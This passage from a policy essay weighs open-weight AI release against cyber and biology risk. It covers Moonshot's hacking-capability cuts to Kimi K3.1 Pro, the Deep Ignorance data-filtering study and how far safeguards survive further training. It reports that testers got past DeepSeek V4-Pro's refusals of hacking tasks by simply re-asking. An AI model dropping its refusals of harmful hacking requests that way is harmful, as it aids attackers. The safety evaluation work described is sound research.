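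To measure the effect of the cuts, the company also trained a version without them. The table gives the scores Constantin reports on Moonshot's test, which requires a model to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

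The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. As a crude assumption, suppose the 100 people's chance of success rises and falls in line with this score. If the uncut model gave them ten successful attacks a year, the released one would give them about nine, which is still about five more than the four they would manage with K3.

Moonshot's cuts to Kimi's hacking ability look more effective when the released model is compared with those already free to download. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On this test, the uncut model would have been the best open model, while the released one is slightly behind DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. An attacker who already had V4.1-Flash therefore gains little, at least on the skill this test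 measures.

The cuts probably achieved so little for two reasons. First, fixing and exploiting software flaws take much the same skill, so a model that codes well will also hack fairly well. Second, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so the cuts came too late to remove anything K3 had already learned.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered from the beginning to remove dangerous knowledge about biology. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might contain such knowledge. For one version, they deleted all the flagged documents, about 8% to 9% of the total. For another, they first had a small AI classifier check some of the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power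 needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

Filtering looks promising for open models because its effect lasted through extensive further training. Anyone with the weights can train a model further, and earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The models still had much less knowledge of the removed topics than an unfiltered model. Further training on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's handling of dangerous topics.

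The protection has limits. Each attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which a government or criminal group could easily afford, so a determined attacker could go much further. The filtered models could also use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with that, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied documents together. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the documents could read them without AI. That is fair for simple facts, but a strong model might explain a difficult paper that a novice could not follow alone.

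The test questions also measured knowledge, not the ability to use it, and the models were about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro. O'Brien and colleagues describe a related experiment by Lee and colleagues, which used even smaller models and at most 500 steps of further training. Neither study shows how well filtering would hold up in a leading model.

Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking, because dangerous biology depends more on specialised facts that a developer can leave out. But honest specialists lose those facts too. With a hosted model, the developer could restore them to trusted users through a separate database, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, which would fit well with verified access. With open weights, everyone gets the same weakened model, just as a pesticide ban applies to every farmer.

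### The case for releasing weights and the case against

Defenders of open release point to benefits that a hosted model can't offer. AISI, which also warns about the risks, notes that people can run an open model without sending data to its maker, adapt it to their own work and rely on it not to change. Some safety research requires the weights. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June 2026, all of Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks, while a downloaded model would have kept working.

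Open models also compete on price. Mozilla found that on 1 September 2026 the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a general index and cost 60% as much. It also argues that groups such as the Māori broadcaster could not have rented what they built, because their languages or needs have no commercial market. Moonshot similarly argues that open models let more organisations inspect the security of their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

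Critics reply that a mistake with open weights is permanent. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that open models are now a few months behind the frontier on ability and far behind on safety. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals just by asking again a few times.

Low cost also lets one person do more harm. AISI estimates that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with a leading closed model and $1.19 with V4-Pro, which did not get as far. At these prices an attacker can pay for repeated attempts. If Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts reflects a constant 10% chance per attempt, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. Real defenders might notice the failures, but an attacker can also move on to another target. The same prices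 help a small charity check its own systems, although it has to fix every serious flaw and an attacker needs to find only one.

Much of the disagreement is about marginal risk, or how much danger each release adds. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But those models come with filters, logs and bans, so they are a poor guide to what an attacker could otherwise use. Other open models are a better comparison, and K3.1 Pro also scores below one of those, DeepSeek's.

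Each release raises the level that the next developer can treat as already available. Moonshot released K3's weights in the summer, and by November the company's free model solved more than twice as many hacking tasks, even though Moonshot had kept to its rule. If every company compares itself only with its nearest rival, the total risk can grow a great deal without any single release appearing to add much.

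Both sides also have money at stake. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Releasing the weights let other companies run the model. OpenAI earns its money mainly from models it hosts, and the same article quotes its head of strategic futures, Dean W. Ball, warning that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

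One developer's restraint achieves little if another releases a similar model, just as banning one pesticide does little if farmers switch to one nearly as toxic. A government can regulate every company in its own country but not those abroad, and the strongest open models are Chinese. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. It is unclear how such controls would apply to a general-purpose model that anyone in the world can download.
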